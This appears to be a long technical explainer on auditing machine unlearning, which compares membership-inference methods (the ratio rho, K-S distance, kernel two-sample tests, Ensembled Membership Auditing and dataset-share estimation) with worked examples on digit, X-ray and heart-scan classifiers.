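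Reasoning would complicate an audit even if OpenAI returned token probabilities. A reasoning model has usually reached its answer in the intermediate text before stating it, so the probability of the final token may be close to 1 regardless of what the model learned about the record.

The services that do return probabilities restrict them in other ways. OpenAI also returns them for at most 20 tokens per step, which is enough for a diagnosis with five possible answers. If the correct token is not among the 20, the auditor knows only that its probability is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%, because 20 others are at least as probable. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists a field for the probabilities of text that the model writes, but none for text that a user sends. An auditor therefore cannot submit a patient's letter and see the probability that the model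 assigns to each word.

### Auditing from labels alone

If the consortium's classifier returned only the name of a condition, the auditor could compute only the simplest of the three measures that Huang and colleagues use for each record, which is whether the answer is correct. The label-only test built on this measure treats a record as training data if the model classifies it correctly.

For single records this test is weak. Let $a_{\text{train}}$ be the model's accuracy on its training data and $a_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy on new data of the same kind. The test correctly identifies a share $a_{\text{train}}$ of the training records and a share $1 - a_{\text{new}}$ of the others. The average of the two is its balanced accuracy:

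$$\frac{a_{\text{train}} + (1 - a_{\text{new}})}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{new}}}{2}.$$

An auditor who sees only predicted labels can guess that a scan was in the training set whenever the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier is right on 99% of its training scans and 91% of new ones, this test has a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the classifier is right on every scan, the test does no better than chance. Probabilities could still help in that case, since the model might give the correct label a probability of 0.999 on scans it trained on and 0.97 on the rest.

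An audit of a whole dataset loses less. Suppose the model had never seen the departing hospital's 7,936 images and was right 91% of the time. If the images were independent, chance alone would move its score by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a score of 99%, 8 points higher, would stand out. But the images were not independent, because the entire collection came from 150 patients and a model that misreads one image of a heart is likely to misread others of the same heart. With 50 patients, and a model that got each patient's images either all right or all wrong, chance would move the score by about 4 points, and the 8-point gap would be much less convincing. The auditor also has to know that 91% is the right expectation for this hospital's scans, and cannot learn this from the target model's labels.

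A more elaborate label-only test recovers some of the missing confidence information by adding noise to each record. The auditor starts with a scan that the model labels correctly and adds more and more noise until the label changes. Training tends to push a record away from the boundary where the model switches to another label, so a record that takes more noise to change its label is more likely to have been in the training set.

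For a simple model the distance to that boundary carries the same information as the confidence. Take a linear model with two classes, whose score for a record $x$ is $s = w \cdot x + b$ and whose confidence in the correct class is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is

$$d = \frac{s}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $\lVert w \rVert$ is 2, a confidence of 0.82 corresponds to a distance of 0.76, and a confidence of 0.99 to a distance of 2.30. Ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. In a neural network the boundary is curved, so the match is only approximate and the auditor has to search in many directions to find the nearest point on it. At 1,000 queries per image, the hospital's dataset would need almost 8 million queries, compared with 7,936 when the model returns probabilities.

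When a language model returns only text, the auditor can still estimate its probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, because the model generates its words partly at random. If the true probability of the correct answer is 0.82, a hundred repetitions will estimate it to within about 4 percentage points. That is too coarse to separate 0.98 from 0.99, which would take several thousand repetitions per record. Estimating the average confidence over the whole dataset takes far fewer questions per record. With 7,936 records, one question each gives the average to within about half a percentage point. However, the counts depend on the provider's sampling settings as well as the model, and the auditor can no longer fix those settings on Gemini 4 or on OpenAI's reasoning models.

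### The other assumptions

Both papers assume that the auditor has the correct label for every query record. A hospital normally has its own diagnoses, so this is one of the easier conditions to meet. The assumption can fail if the consortium relabelled the scans before training, because the model would then have learned to give a high probability to a different label.

The auditor must also be able to trust the outputs, but a reply from an API does not prove which model produced it. A provider that still has a list of the departing hospital's scans could recognise them when the auditor submits them, then answer from another model or lower the reported confidence. The audit itself can give the provider such a list, because the hospital has to send the provider the records it wants removed. On 26 October 2026, Google began storing requests by default for new paid projects on one of its main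 interfaces. A careful auditor should turn this setting off.

Outputs can also mislead an auditor when nobody intends them to. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer suspected that OpenAI's API was accepting certain sampling settings and then ignoring them. That was speculation, but a user who sees only the replies would find it hard to rule out.

The model must stay the same while the auditor tests it, but commercial services don't guarantee this. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. By 8 October it had deprecated the model and was automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor who spread queries over those eight weeks could have received answers from two models under one name. Google also offers model names ending in "latest", which it switches to newer models from time to time. Google Cloud's terms suit an audit better because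 they include published retirement dates, the earliest in January 2027.

Calibration data are harder to find. In their main experiment on digits, Liu and Tsaftaris drew the calibration data and the target model's training data from the same collection of house-number photographs, so the two matched about as closely as possible. Huang and colleagues calibrated their X-ray audit with 4,000 images from the same collection as the training data. A departing hospital has no access to the other members' scans. It could use public scans, or scans it made after leaving, as long as none had reached the consortium. Either set may differ from the training data in scanner, patients or image quality.

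Finally, the auditor needs enough computing power to train at least one model like the target. This is realistic for the heart-scan classifier, which has four blocks of filters and one output layer and was trained on at most about 25,000 images, but an outside auditor would have neither the training method nor the computing power to imitate a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

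## How can the distribution of a model's outputs show whether a dataset was forgotten?

An auditor who has the target model's confidence on every query record can examine the distribution of those confidences. If the query records still influence the model, more of the confidences should be close to 1 than if the model had never been trained on those records. The auditor can test for this without judging any record individually.

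In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) used this idea to detect cheating on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers train on 1.2 million images and report their models' accuracy on 50,000 validation images. The validation labels are public, so a developer can inflate the score by secretly training on those images. ImageNet also has a test set whose labels are not public. A model trained on neither the validation nor the test images should be about equally confident on both.

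The auditor compares the two sets using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) distance. For each confidence level $x$, the auditor calculates the share of each set with a confidence of $x$ or less. Plotting these shares against $x$ gives one rising curve per set, called a cumulative distribution. The K-S distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if every confidence in one set is below every confidence in the other.

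Sablayrolles and colleagues then deliberately leaked some validation images into the training data. The check detected the leak when they included 10 of the 50 validation images in each category, because a gap as large as the one they measured had a less than 0.01% probability of arising by chance. With 5 leaked, that probability was 6.8% for one network and 1.4% for another, which they did not accept as proof. With 1 leaked, it was 89% and 49%.

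A departing hospital could run the same check without training any models if it had a second set of scans, from the same scanner and similar patients, that never reached the consortium. Liu and Tsaftaris adopted the K-S distance but did not assume that the auditor has such a set. Their method compares different models' outputs on the same query records.

### How the method works

1. Train a model on the query dataset, using the same design as the target model. This is the query-trained model.
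2. Collect a calibration dataset from the same domain, check that it shares no record with the query dataset, and train a calibration model on it.
3. Run every query record through the target, query-trained and calibration models, and note each model's confidence in the correct label.
4. Draw the cumulative distribution of the confidences for each model.
5. Measure the K-S distance from the target model to the query-trained model, and from the calibration model to the query-trained model.
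6. Divide the first distance by the second.

In symbols, let $c_i^M$ be the confidence of model $M$ on query record $i$. The cumulative distribution for $M$ and the K-S distance between two models are

$$F_M(x) = \frac{\text{number of records with } c_i^M \le x}{N}, \qquad KS(F, G) = \sup_x |F(x) - G(x)|,$$

and the result of the audit is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{KS(F_{\text{query}}, F_{\text{target}})}{KS(F_{\text{query}}, F_{\text{cal}})}.$$

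The auditor concludes that the target model has forgotten the query dataset if $\rho$ is 1 or more, and that it has not if $\rho$ is below 1.

Five scans are enough to work through an example by hand. Suppose the models give them these confidences, sorted from lowest to highest:

- Query-trained model: 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99
- Target model: 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99
- Calibration model: 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95

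The table gives the share of scans at or below several confidence levels, and the gaps between the curves.

| Confidence level | Query-trained | Target | Calibration | Gap, target to query-trained | Gap, calibration to query-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
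| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gaps are 0.4 and 0.8, so $\rho$ is 0.5 and the verdict is "not forgotten".

Sorting the confidences discards the link between each scan and its confidence, so two models that are unsure about completely different scans can have a K-S distance of zero.

### Why the ratio has a denominator

A model can produce similar outputs for similar datasets even when they share no records. The distance between a model trained on the query records and one trained without them depends on that similarity, so no fixed distance can mean "forgotten" in every case. The calibration model gives the auditor a distance for comparison.

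Liu and Tsaftaris argue that a larger calibration dataset covers more of the domain and so resembles the query dataset more closely. A large enough one should give roughly the smallest distance a model can reach without the query records. Any target model trained without them should be at least that far away, so $\rho$ should be 1 or above. They give no matching argument for models that did use the records, but the distance was smaller in all their experiments. The argument fails if the target's training data resemble the query dataset more than the calibration data do.

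A test of statistical significance cannot replace the ratio. Sablayrolles and colleagues used a formula of Smirnov's, which gives the gap that chance alone would exceed with probability $\alpha$ when comparing sets of $n$ and $m$ records:

$$t = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

With 60,000 records in each set and $\alpha$ at 5%, $t$ is about 0.008. Yet Liu and Tsaftaris measured a distance of 0.049 between two models that had both been trained on the same 60,000 images. Smirnov's formula accounts for chance in which records the auditor has, but not for the randomness of training.

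### Results on digits and heart scans

In the first experiment, the query dataset was MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and the calibration dataset was SVHN, the collection of house-number photographs. In the second, the query dataset consisted of the heart images from the stronger scanner, and the calibration dataset consisted of those from the weaker one. The table shows each target model's distance to the query-trained model and the resulting $\rho$.

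| Target model's training data | Digits, distance | Digits, $\rho$ | Heart scans, distance | Heart scans, $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query data only | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| 50% of calibration data | 0.669 | 1.122 | 0.885 | 1.146 |
| 75% of calibration data | 0.652 | 1.094 | 0.793 | 1.027 |
| All calibration data | 0.596 | 1.000 | 0.772 | 1.000 |
| All calibration data + 10% of query data | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.579 | 0.750 |
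| All calibration data + 50% of query data | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.529 | 0.685 |
| All calibration data + all query data | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.133 |

The distance in the "all calibration data" row is the denominator of every ratio in its column. For the model trained on SVHN and a tenth of MNIST, for example, $\rho$ is 0.056 divided by 0.596, or 0.094. Liu and Tsaftaris also tried a target model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no digits, and got the highest ratio, 1.606.

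The verdict is correct in every row, but the two values of exactly 1.000 are not evidence for the method. In those rows, the target's training data and the calibration data are the same, so the numerator and denominator are the same measurement. If Liu and Tsaftaris had trained the target and calibration models separately, $\rho$ would probably have been slightly above or below 1, more or less at random.

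This is a serious problem for an honest provider. Suppose the consortium retrains on all the remaining scans, and the auditor has calibration data that match those scans perfectly. The expected $\rho$ is then about 1, which is also the threshold, so the audit could return a false alarm almost half the time. Liu and Tsaftaris advise repeating the experiment when $\rho$ is close to 1, but that would not help here because the average over many repetitions would also be about 1.

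The heart-scan result of 1.027 is also less reliable than it looks, because it exceeds the threshold by only 0.021 in K-S distance, while two models trained on the same scans from the stronger scanner differed by 0.036.

Except for the CIFAR-10 model, every target that had not used the query data was trained on all or part of the calibration dataset. The calibration model had therefore been trained on all the data these targets had. The argument for the threshold works best under this condition, but an outside auditor would not be able to meet it.

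The mixed models show more about what $\rho$ measures. Suppose a provider keeps a share $p$ of the query records in the training data. If the target model treated those records as the query-trained model does, and all the others as the calibration model does, its curve would be a weighted average of the two:

$$F_{\text{target}} = p\,F_{\text{query}} + (1-p)\,F_{\text{cal}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = 1 - p.$$

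Keeping 10% of the records would then give a $\rho$ of 0.9. The actual $\rho$ was 0.750 on the heart scans and 0.094 on the digits. A model trained on 6,000 handwritten digits had evidently become confident on the other 54,000 too. Most of the fall in $\rho$ came from images the model had never seen, so on this task the ratio mainly shows whether the target model learned to recognize handwritten digits. If a provider deleted every query image but trained on handwritten digits from another source, $\rho$ would probably also be low, and the audit would raise a false alarm.

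Liu and Tsaftaris could not have noticed this, because their query and calibration data came from visibly different sources. Sablayrolles and colleagues had already shown that datasets from different sources are much easier to distinguish than datasets from the same source. They needed 10 to 20 images to distinguish ImageNet's training set from an unrelated collection of photographs, but about 500 to distinguish it from ImageNet's validation set.

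### The 2021 re-test

Huang and colleagues tested the method with training, calibration and query data from the same source. They had a reason to look for failures because they were proposing their own method, Ensembled Membership Auditing, which starts from verdicts on single records. Their paper is inconsistent about which side of the threshold for $\rho$ means forgotten, so the verdicts below follow Liu and Tsaftaris's rule that a value of 1 or more means forgotten.

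They trained a digit classifier on 10,000 MNIST images and used 1,000 other MNIST images for calibration. To imitate a poor calibration dataset, they added noise to some of the calibration images and rotated others. They audited 2,000 MNIST images that were not in the classifier's training data. With 90% of the calibration images intact, $\rho$ was 0.86, and with half intact it was 0.94. Both results were false alarms, as were the results for the percentages in between.

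Damage to the calibration images also caused the opposite error, clearing datasets that had not been forgotten. Huang and colleagues audited five sets of 2,000 images that the classifier had trained on. With at least 70% of the calibration images intact, all five sets correctly scored below 1. With 60% intact, three of the five reached 1, and with 50% intact all five did, scoring 1.04 to 1.07. Only the denominator of $\rho$ depends on the calibration dataset, so a provider that kept all the data could pass because the auditor's calibration images were flawed.

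The chest X-ray results were worse. The target model had trained on 4,000 X-rays, and Huang and colleagues audited them in five sets of 800. All five sets scored between 1.19 and 1.32, even with an undamaged calibration dataset, so all five audits were false clearances. Unseen X-rays from the same collection scored 0.99 to 1.09. Unseen X-rays of children, from a different collection, scored 0.53 with an undamaged calibration dataset, a false alarm.

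A different threshold would not fix this, because the scores were in the reverse of the order the method relies on. For a given calibration dataset, the X-rays used in training always scored higher than the unseen X-rays, and the MNIST images used in training also scored higher than the unseen MNIST images.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the K-S distance may work poorly when there are few classes. Their plots show the target and the query-trained model giving largely overlapping confidences on the X-rays, yet the K-S distance was large. This can happen because the distance doesn't depend on how far apart two confidences are. If one model gives every X-ray 0.998 and another gives every X-ray 0.999, the K-S distance is 1, the maximum. Classifiers whose confidences are all close to 1 can easily produce large K-S distances from such small differences.

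Dataset size may also have contributed. The query-trained model had only 800 training X-rays, while the target and calibration models had 4,000 each. If all three made the same number of passes through their data, the query-trained model was adjusted a fifth as many times and may have ended up less confident, even on its own training images. The target could then be more confident than the query-trained model. Because the K-S distance counts a difference in either direction, the calibration model, which had not seen the images, could end up closer to the query-trained model than the target did. Liu and Tsaftaris say their classifiers were all well trained, but a hospital with only a few hundred scans may not be able to train one that well.

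### Kernel two-sample tests

The K-S distance compares one number per observation, while kernel tests can compare several at once. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) applied a family of such tests to unlearning. Ribero described the work for a wider audience in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, published on Google Research's website in June 2026.

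A kernel is a function $k(x, y)$ that measures how similar two observations are. A common choice is close to 1 for observations that nearly coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The standard kernel measure of the difference between two samples, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}.$$

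If the average similarity is 0.9 within one sample, 0.8 within the other and 0.5 between them, the squared MMD is $0.9 + 0.8 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. If the samples come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel.

To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the tester pools the two samples, splits the pool randomly into two groups, and recomputes the measure. After repeating this many times, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal if the original value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones. If the distributions are equal, the test wrongly rejects that hypothesis at most 5% of the time, for any sample size. The risk of missing a real difference has no such fixed limit, but Ribero and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it falls towards zero as the samples grow.

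In their unlearning experiment, Ribero and colleagues tested methods for making a model forget ten randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10. Each observation is a whole model, not a record. One sample consists of models retrained without those images, and the other of models that went through an unlearning method. They trained 5,000 small image classifiers for each procedure and used them in ten groups of 500.

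The tester needs only outputs from each model, but someone has to run the training and unlearning procedures hundreds of times. Ribero motivates the framework by noting that auditors often have neither the model's internals nor the training data. But an auditor who can only query one deployed classifier could not produce either sample. Like the guessing game that Sarmasarkar and colleagues published a month later, these tests can show that an unlearning method is faulty but cannot confirm that a particular model has forgotten the data.

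Ribero and colleagues also built a test that matches the definition of certified unlearning. It uses the hockey-stick divergence, which for an unlearned model $U$ and a retrained model $R$ is

$$HS_\varepsilon(U \,\|\, R) = \max_T \left[ P(U \in T) - e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in T) \right].$$

This is the smallest $\delta$ for which the first of the two inequalities in that definition holds. Suppose 10% of retrained models and 30% of unlearned models give a certain image a confidence above 0.9. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the definition allows $e^1 \times 10\%$, or 27.2%, which the unlearned models exceed by 2.8 percentage points. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0, they exceed the allowed 10% by 20 points. Nobody can try every possible set $T$, so the test estimates the ratio of each observation's probability under unlearning to its probability under retraining. It then takes as $T$ the observations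 for which that ratio is at least $e^\varepsilon$.

The next table shows how often the tests rejected each procedure. The two-sample columns use the hockey-stick test. Two of the procedures fully retrain the model without the ten images, but with slightly different settings from the reference models.

| Procedure | Two-sample test, $\varepsilon = 0$ | Two-sample test, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Three-sample test |
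|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with half as many passes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing the units most active on the forgotten images | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Weakening the parameters most important to them | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Training on them with random labels, then on the rest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

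With an $\varepsilon$ of 0, the two-sample test rejected every model, including those that had never seen the ten images. In an audit, rejecting those models would be a false alarm. The 5% guarantee still holds, but only for providers whose models have exactly the same distribution as the reference models, which excludes a provider that retrains with a different batch size. Ribero and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Yu and colleagues that the usual unlearning methods cannot match retraining exactly unless they account for the path the original training took. A sensitive enough two-sample test will therefore reject methods that ignore this path every time.

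To fix this, Ribero and colleagues use a three-sample test of whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones, which were trained on the data to be forgotten. The test measures both distances with the MMD and rejects an unlearning method only if the evidence shows that its models are closer to the originals. Both kinds of retraining and the random-label method passed. The researchers used simplified versions of the unlearning methods and warn against ranking the methods on these results.

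The three-sample test is much more lenient towards providers. A method passes if its models are equally far from the retrained and the original models, or if the samples are too small to show a difference. It also passes if its models are only slightly closer to the retrained models, even when much of the data's influence remains. A hospital that wants every trace of its scans removed would need a stricter standard.

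## How can verdicts on single records be pooled into a verdict on a dataset?

The kernel tests need hundreds of models, but an auditor with one deployed model can apply membership inference to each query record, then pool the guesses into a verdict on the whole dataset. A single guess is often wrong. Huang and colleagues put the accuracy of the best methods of their time at about 70% on benchmark datasets, but even a weak tendency in the guesses can become clear over thousands of records.

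In Ensembled Membership Auditing (EMA), the auditor trains one comparison model instead of the two that the ratio $\rho$ requires. That model does not depend on the query records, so the auditor can reuse it for other query datasets.

### How Ensembled Membership Auditing works

1. Split the calibration dataset into two parts and train a calibration model on the first part, with the algorithm that trained the target model.
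2. Compute three measures of the calibration model's output (correctness, confidence and negative entropy) for every record in both parts.
3. For each measure, choose the threshold that best separates the first part, which the calibration model trained on, from the second part, which it did not.
4. Compute the same three measures for every query record on the target model. Flag a record as memorised if at least one measure reaches its threshold.
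5. Write the flags as a list of ones and zeros and compare it with a list containing only ones, using a t-test. The resulting p-value is the EMA score. A score of 0.1 or less means "not memorised".

For a model $f$ and a record $x$ with correct label $y$, the three measures are

$$g_{\text{corr}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the most probable class is } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad g_{\text{conf}} = f(x)_y \qquad g_{\text{entr}} = \sum_j f(x)_j \ln f(x)_j.$$

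Negative entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It is 0 if one class gets all the probability and −1.61 if five classes share it equally. For the patient with probabilities of 0.82, 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, it is −0.68. It does not depend on the correct label, so it is also close to 0 when a model gives a wrong diagnosis nearly all the probability.

The threshold for each measure is the value with the highest balanced accuracy, here the average of the share of the first part that reaches the threshold and the share of the second part that falls below it. If 90% of the first part reaches a confidence threshold of 0.95 and 40% of the second part falls below it, the balanced accuracy is 65%.

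The rule that any one measure is enough flags records easily. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes an alternative that uses formal combination tests to merge several signals into a single score.

A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the difference that chance could produce. The all-ones list has an average of 1 and no spread. If the flags have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over $N$ records, the test statistic is

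$$t = \frac{\mu - 1}{\sigma / \sqrt{N}}.$$

Huang and colleagues add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ so the formula still works when all the flags are equal. The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if both lists came from the same distribution.

### Results on digits and X-rays

Huang and colleagues tested EMA on the same digit and X-ray classifiers as $\rho$. The digit classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the X-ray classifier was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. For each, they audited the five sets used in training and two unseen sets, and repeated every audit with six calibration datasets, from undamaged to half damaged.

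EMA scored 1.00 on every set used in training and 0.00 on every unseen set, whatever the quality of the calibration data. All 84 verdicts were correct, a large improvement on $\rho$. But they concern only two target models, so they count as far fewer than 84 independent successes.

Smaller query datasets caused false alarms. With 200 unseen MNIST digits, EMA gave the wrong verdict with one of the six calibration datasets. With 50, 20 or 5 digits, it was wrong with all six. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to damaged calibration data, but the scores with undamaged data were also above the cut-off, at 0.16, 0.32 and 0.35. On the X-rays, EMA was right with 50 records and mostly right with 20, but it judged every unseen set of 5 to be memorised. It never failed to detect a set used in training.

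### Three records can decide the verdict

The formula for $t$ explains both the perfect scores and the failures. What follows is a calculation from that formula, not a result that Huang and colleagues report. Suppose $z$ of the $N$ query records are unflagged. Then

$$\mu = 1 - \frac{z}{N}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{z}{N}\left(1 - \frac{z}{N}\right)}, \qquad |t| = \sqrt{\frac{z}{1 - z/N}} \approx \sqrt{z}.$$

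For a large dataset, the size of the dataset almost disappears from the result.

| Unflagged records | Size of $t$ | EMA score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Memorised |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | Memorised |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.16 | Memorised |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.08 | Not memorised |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.00 (rounded) | Not memorised |

The published results for small query datasets include scores of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The score of 0.35 for five digits also fits, because one unflagged record slightly raises the p-value in such a small set.

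Three unflagged records are therefore enough to clear a dataset of 2,000 records, or one of two million. A score of 1.00 means that EMA flagged every record. The training sets scored 1.00 because the two models had fitted them so well that EMA flagged all 10,000 digits and all 4,000 X-rays.

Many models fit their training data less closely. Suppose one training record in 1,000 goes unflagged, independently of the others. If the provider keeps all 2,000 query records, EMA will wrongly clear them about 32% of the time. For the departing hospital's 7,936 heart scans, the figure is nearly 99%. A larger query dataset therefore makes a false clearance more likely, although more data usually makes a test more reliable.

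*A unified method to revoke the private data of patients* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) used EMA to audit several models trained on MNIST. A small network trained on 10,000 digits scored 1 on 100 of its own training images, 0.34 on 500 and 0.086 on 2,000. The 0.1 rule would therefore wrongly indicate that the network had not trained on those 2,000 images. The network scored about $10^{-21}$ on 2,000 unseen digits, so the training images were still easy to tell apart from unseen ones. The error came from the cut-off, which is based on the assumption that every record a model trained on will be flagged.

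EMA did catch one inadequate attempt at removal in the same experiments. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted the existing last layer of a network, using data without the records to be forgotten, the score on those records stayed at 1. But when they retrained the last layer from scratch and left the earlier layers unchanged, the score on 1,000 records was 0.014, which corresponds to six unflagged records. This model passes the audit, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that retraining the last layers is not enough to forget the data.

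*Is EMA Robust?* (Alag, Huang and Li, 2023) reports a pattern of false negatives on large datasets with dropout (switching off random units during training), pruning (deleting parameters) and MemGuard, a defence that disturbs the probabilities a model returns. If "negative" means "not used", these are false clearances. Dropout and pruning can both make a model fit its training data less closely, so the calculation would predict such errors.

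### Why the flags mostly count mistakes

Correctness can only be 0 or 1. A threshold of 0 would flag every record and have a balanced accuracy of 50%. A threshold of 1 gives the label-only test, whose balanced accuracy is above 50% whenever the calibration model is more accurate on the records it trained on than on the others. The threshold is then 1, and EMA flags every record that the target model classifies correctly. Confidence and negative entropy can only add flags to records the target model misclassifies, for example when it gives a wrong answer very high probability. EMA therefore largely counts the target model's errors.

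Another published experiment shows how readily EMA flags records. Huang and colleagues also tried a K-S test in place of the t-test. For two lists of $N$ ones and zeros, the K-S distance is $z/N$, where $z$ is the number of unflagged images, and its p-value is roughly $2e^{-z^2/N}$. On the 2,000 unseen MNIST digits, the K-S version gave p-values between 0.08 and 0.27, which correspond to between 63 and 80 unflagged images. EMA had therefore flagged at least 96% of the digits the model had never seen. The same calculation for the unseen X-rays, with undamaged calibration data, suggests that EMA flagged about 92%.

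A majority vote over the flags would fail because almost every record gets a flag, whether the dataset was retained or removed. Huang and colleagues rejected majority voting because single guesses are only about 70% accurate, but that accuracy would be more than enough if the errors were balanced. If 70% of training records and 30% of unseen records got a flag, a retained dataset of 2,000 records would have about 1,400 flags and a removed one about 600.

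An error count also makes it harder to clear a more accurate model. Suppose a provider has removed everything and 2% of unseen records go unflagged. The query dataset then needs about 315 records to give the provider a 95% chance of passing. If the model generalises so well that only 0.1% go unflagged, the dataset needs 6,300. The false alarms with 50 digits fit this pattern, because only about two of 50 unseen digits would go unflagged.

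### The choice of null hypothesis

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the tester rejects only if the data would be surprising if it were true. EMA's null hypothesis is that the model memorised the query dataset. A low p-value is evidence against memorisation, but a high one is only weak evidence for it, because the auditor may have had too few records to reject the null hypothesis.

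Huang and colleagues describe the EMA score as the probability that the model memorised the data, but the score is a p-value, which is not that probability. In several of their tests, five unseen digits scored 1.00. If the method flags 96% of unseen digits, it will flag all five in a set about 80% of the time. A regulator who took the score as near-certain proof of memorisation would then falsely accuse a provider because its model had read five digits correctly.

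There is a good argument for making "memorised" the default in a removal audit. It puts the burden of proof on the provider, and a valid test with a cut-off of 0.1 should wrongly clear a retained dataset at most 10% of the time. But EMA's limit holds only if EMA flags every record the model trained on. Under that assumption, a single unflagged record would be enough to reject that default, and the t-test would be unnecessary. If one training record in 200 goes unflagged, the false clearance rate for a retained dataset of 2,000 records rises to 99.7%.

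Dataset inference, a related technique, uses the opposite default. It tests whether a model trained on a particular dataset, often to support a claim of unauthorised use. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) gives its null hypothesis as

$$H_0: \text{mean score of suspect records} \le \text{mean score of unseen records},$$

where a higher score indicates membership. The tester rejects this hypothesis if the p-value from Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in spread, is below 0.01. The two sets must come from the same distribution, or the test may mistake an ordinary difference between them for a sign of training.

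If the default assumption is that the model did not use the data, rejecting it is evidence that the model did. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) treats a failure to reject as inconclusive. This protects providers against false accusations, but it also means they cannot use such a result to prove removal.

An auditor could keep EMA's default and replace the all-ones list with a measured flag rate. This would require training a comparison model on the query records, which gives up part of EMA's saving. If that model left one record in 1,000 unflagged, six or more of 2,000 retained records would go unflagged by chance less than 2% of the time. Six would therefore be a reasonable cut-off for rejecting the hypothesis that the provider kept all 2,000 records, but rejecting it would not show that the provider had removed them all.

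### When the provider keeps part of the data

Suppose a provider deletes 1,000 of the 2,000 query records, and the new model misclassifies 2% of the images it has not trained on. It will make about 20 errors on the deleted half. If all 20 go unflagged, $t$ is about 4.5 and the EMA score is about 0.000007, so EMA clears the whole dataset while half of it is still in use. If every retained record is flagged, a provider could delete just 315 records at random, 16% of the total, and pass 95% of the time. Liu and Tsaftaris counted a model that kept a tenth of the query records as "not forgotten", so by their standard both results are false clearances.

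Zhou and colleagues audited mixtures of training and unseen records and found that the EMA score fell with the share of training records. They took this as a sign that the audit was robust. The formula predicts this trend, but the trend does not help an auditor who has to choose between two verdicts.

Other yes-or-no methods have similar trouble. *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, one based on dataset inference and one on marks placed in the data. Both were always right when a model had trained on all of a dataset or none of it. When a model had trained on only part of it, their verdicts fluctuated, so a method might report use at 50% of the data but no use at 60%.

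Tong and colleagues therefore estimate the share of the dataset that a model used. They start with a flag $m_i$ for each record, which can come from any membership test, and correct it for the test's known error rates:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{m_i - FPR}{TPR - FPR}.$$

$TPR$ is the share of training records that get a flag, and $FPR$ is the share of unseen records that do. To measure both rates, the auditor trains at least one reference model on a random half of the query dataset, along with other data, and counts the flags in each half.

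In the example above, the test flags every retained record and 98% of the deleted ones, so 99% of the whole set gets a flag. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{0.99 - 0.98}{1 - 0.98} = 0.5.$$

The same flags that led EMA to clear the dataset thus give the correct share, but with 2,000 records the 95% confidence interval is wide, at 50% plus or minus 22 percentage points. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the measured rates. If the true $FPR$ is 97% and the auditor uses 98%, the estimate falls from 50% to 25%. A test that flagged 70% of training records and 30% of unseen ones would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 5 points.

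Tong and colleagues tested their method on three sets of small photographs with three types of network. They varied the share of records used in training from 0 to 100% in five-point steps and trained 30 target models for each share. They report a maximum error below 10 percentage points, even with a single reference model. These tests mostly assumed that the provider had picked the retained records at random. If the provider keeps mainly records that are hard to detect, the overall error rates no longer apply to the retained records. The auditor then has to correct separately for each group of records, which requires some idea of how the provider chose them.

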